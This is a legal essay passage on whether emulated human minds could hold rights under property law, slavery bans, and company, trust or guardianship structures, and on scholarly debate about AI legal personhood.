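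Ownership becomes less clear if an emulated mind escapes. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) asks who should own AI that runs without supervision. If someone can trace the AI to its creator, he would usually give it to the creator under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of a thing also owns what it produces. If nobody can trace it and it runs on a cloud provider's servers, he would give it to whoever first decrypts it and takes custody. If nobody would find that worthwhile, he suggests paying bounties.

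Fagan is worried about untaxed software, and his proposal is sensible for software. If it applied to an emulation who had fled her owner, it would reward strangers for catching her and let them keep her. A legislature that adopted his rules would need an exception for emulations.

### Whether the ban on slavery applies

The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude in the United States, except as punishment for a crime. Unlike most of the Constitution, the ban binds private owners as well as governments, and its text does not use the word "person".

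An animal rights group relied on that wording in 2011, when it sued SeaWorld on behalf of five orcas. The federal judge dismissed the case the next year because he read slavery as applying only to humans. The emulation would have to persuade a court that she is human enough for the amendment to cover her. She could point out that the people it freed had been property under state law, so being legal property can't by itself exclude someone from its protection. The firm would reply that everyone in 1865 knew the slaves were human beings.

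The international ban on slavery also applies to an emulation only if she is a person. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". If she is a person, the words "any or all" would make both full and limited ownership of her illegal. An owner who gave up the power to hurt her but kept the power to sell her would still be holding a slave.

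The firm could not escape slavery law by calling its deed a contract. In *The Queen v Tang* (2008), Australia's High Court upheld the conviction of a brothel owner for holding five Thai women as slaves. Nobody could legally own the women, and they had agreed to come to Australia to work, but the court looked at the powers the brothel owner actually used, including buying them and controlling where they went.

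Marinotti and Lubin are more pessimistic about contracts. They analyse the television comedy *Upload*, in which a dying man accepts a company's terms of service on a hospital trolley and wakes up in its digital afterlife with no right to work, own anything or sue. They argue that California's courts would uphold such terms. To void a standard-form contract there, the signer must show that the terms were grossly one-sided as well as agreed to under pressure, and the show's courts don't count mistreatment of an upload as mistreatment of anybody.

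That is probably too pessimistic about the signing itself, since Nathan was still a person when he signed, and terms that take away all his rights look extremely one-sided. But Marinotti and Lubin are right that an upload without personhood can't sue if the company later breaks its promises.

A different treaty, a 1956 convention banning debt bondage, would be relevant to a founding debt. In debt bondage, someone pledges her labour as security, and either the work doesn't reduce the debt or the length and nature of the work aren't limited. If an emulation earns $12, pays $2 in interest and never clears her loan, it is more likely an ordinary bad loan than debt bondage, provided she chooses her own employer and the lender can claim only money. If the lender assigns her work, the arrangement begins to look like bondage.

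### Companies, trusts and guardians

An emulation who can't be a legal person might still control a company, which is one. In a 2014 article that Fagan cites, the American law professor Shawn Bayern described how software could run a limited liability company with no owners. Someone sets up the company as its only member, writes an operating agreement that requires it to follow the software's decisions, and then resigns. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue.

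The widely used model statute for these companies dissolves them after 90 days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept a company designed to have no members, and I know of no court that has.

The route also requires a founder who already controls the emulation's saved state, and the firm in this example would never give up that control. It would suit a lawyer who formed the company while she was alive and left her scan to it. Even then, the emulation would legally be the company's software, and if the company went bankrupt, its creditors could claim her along with its other property.

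Legislators may close this route. The sponsors of Tennessee's law were reacting partly to companies that had appointed AI chief executives, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

A more conventional option is for the lawyer to leave her scan, a machine and some money to a trustee, with instructions to run her and treat her well. Davis mentions that Utah already lets people leave money in trust for a pet, and counts the pet as a legal person for that limited purpose. Pet statutes cover animals, so an emulation would need a more general trust that serves a purpose and has no human beneficiary. Many states stop enforcing these trusts after 21 years, which an emulation would experience as 105 years if run at five times human speed, or about a week at a thousandth of human speed.

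Courts appoint guardians for children and for adults who can't manage their own affairs, but both are already legal persons. An emulation would need a new statute to become one, perhaps like the one that made New Zealand's Whanganui River a legal person with human representatives. Muzyka suggests a form of guardianship for an emulation whose original is still alive. The original would approve most of the emulation's actions for three to five years, after which the emulation would become an independent adult. He admits that the emulation of a five-year-old would then come of age when the original was ten. The original would also have a conflict of interest as guardian if both wanted the same job.

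| Route | What she gains | What she still lacks | How she could lose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | Property, contracts and lawsuits in the company's name | Any rights of her own | Bankruptcy, dissolution or a change in company law |
| Trust | Money and hardware that a trustee must use for her | Control over the trustee, who legally owns her | The time limit, or a trustee whom nobody supervises |
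| Guardian | Somebody who can go to court for her | The final say over her own life | Repeal of the statute |

Muzyka also describes a seemingly simpler alternative to guardianship, in which the law would treat the emulation as the original's adult descendant, with the same surname and her own first name. She would be responsible for her actions from the start but would have no claim to the original's property or board seat. Courts would not have to decide whether the two are the same person, and the approach extends easily to ten copies. It fits less well when the original is dead and the emulation remembers earning the money that goes to a nephew.

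### Whether the law should make artificial persons

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) argues that companies and trusts are the wrong model for any being that is owed basic rights, because they can be undone. The paper distinguishes fictional persons, which the law creates for convenience, from non-fictional persons, whom the law recognises because of what they already are. A court can dissolve a company when policy requires it, but a human being's rights to life, due process and freedom from slavery don't depend on being useful.

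In their view, a fictional person can't become a non-fictional one, so giving an emulation a company would not be a first step towards giving her human rights. They tentatively favour non-fictional personhood for some future AI systems with sufficiently human-like abilities, while keeping today's systems as objects. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI can suffer. They expect the law to contradict itself if people start marrying, freeing and leaving money to things it classes as objects.

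An emulation is a better candidate for legal identity than any AI that Alexander and colleagues discuss, because she already has relatives, a career and perhaps a marriage. She would have no birth certificate, but they quote a United Nations definition under which an official identification authority can confer legal identity on someone whose birth nobody registered. Copies would be harder cases because the proposal covers only systems that are distinct individuals. An official would have to decide whether a copy that has run for ten seconds already counts as one.

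They also warn against treating anything as part person and part object, citing slavery as a case that led to incoherent law and eventually to war. This is a strong argument against limited ownership, but a much weaker one against founding debt or a sale of income shares, since a free adult can owe money without becoming partly a thing. Similarly, a child is a full person even though the law lets her make few decisions.

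Chesterman, by contrast, argues that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. A court can trace a company's decisions back to the humans who make it up, but giving an AI legal personality might let its makers escape blame. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell a crash victim to sue the car, even though the car owns nothing.

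This danger remains with emulations, since a firm could have a penniless emulation approve unsafe buildings and let her take the blame when one collapses. But nobody proposes to deny personhood to poor human engineers for this reason. The usual answer is to hold the employer liable as well, which a court could do whether or not the emulation was a person.

Chesterman also objects that comparing AI with slaves confuses sentience with simulation, because people see a mind in anything that talks like one. This objection is fair for a chatbot but less convincing for a working model of a human brain, although it would be correct if such a model felt nothing. His advice concerns present AI, and he accepts that more advanced systems may force lawyers to think again.

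The state laws leave little opportunity to do so. The Regulatory Review states that none of them expires or requires a scientific review, and suggests either a ten-year limit or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has changed. Since most forecasts put human emulation decades away, a legislature with a ten-year limit would probably have to vote on its law several times before the first emulation existed.

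Legislators could also exempt emulations explicitly. They would then have to define the term, because a company might try to pass off a chatbot trained on a dead man's diary as an emulation of him. Talking to the program can't settle whether it is an emulation, so the statute would have to require evidence of how it was made, such as the scan, the wiring map and the recordings used to tune the model. The firm holding the emulation would usually have this evidence, so the court would need the power to make the firm hand it over before deciding whether the emulation was a person.
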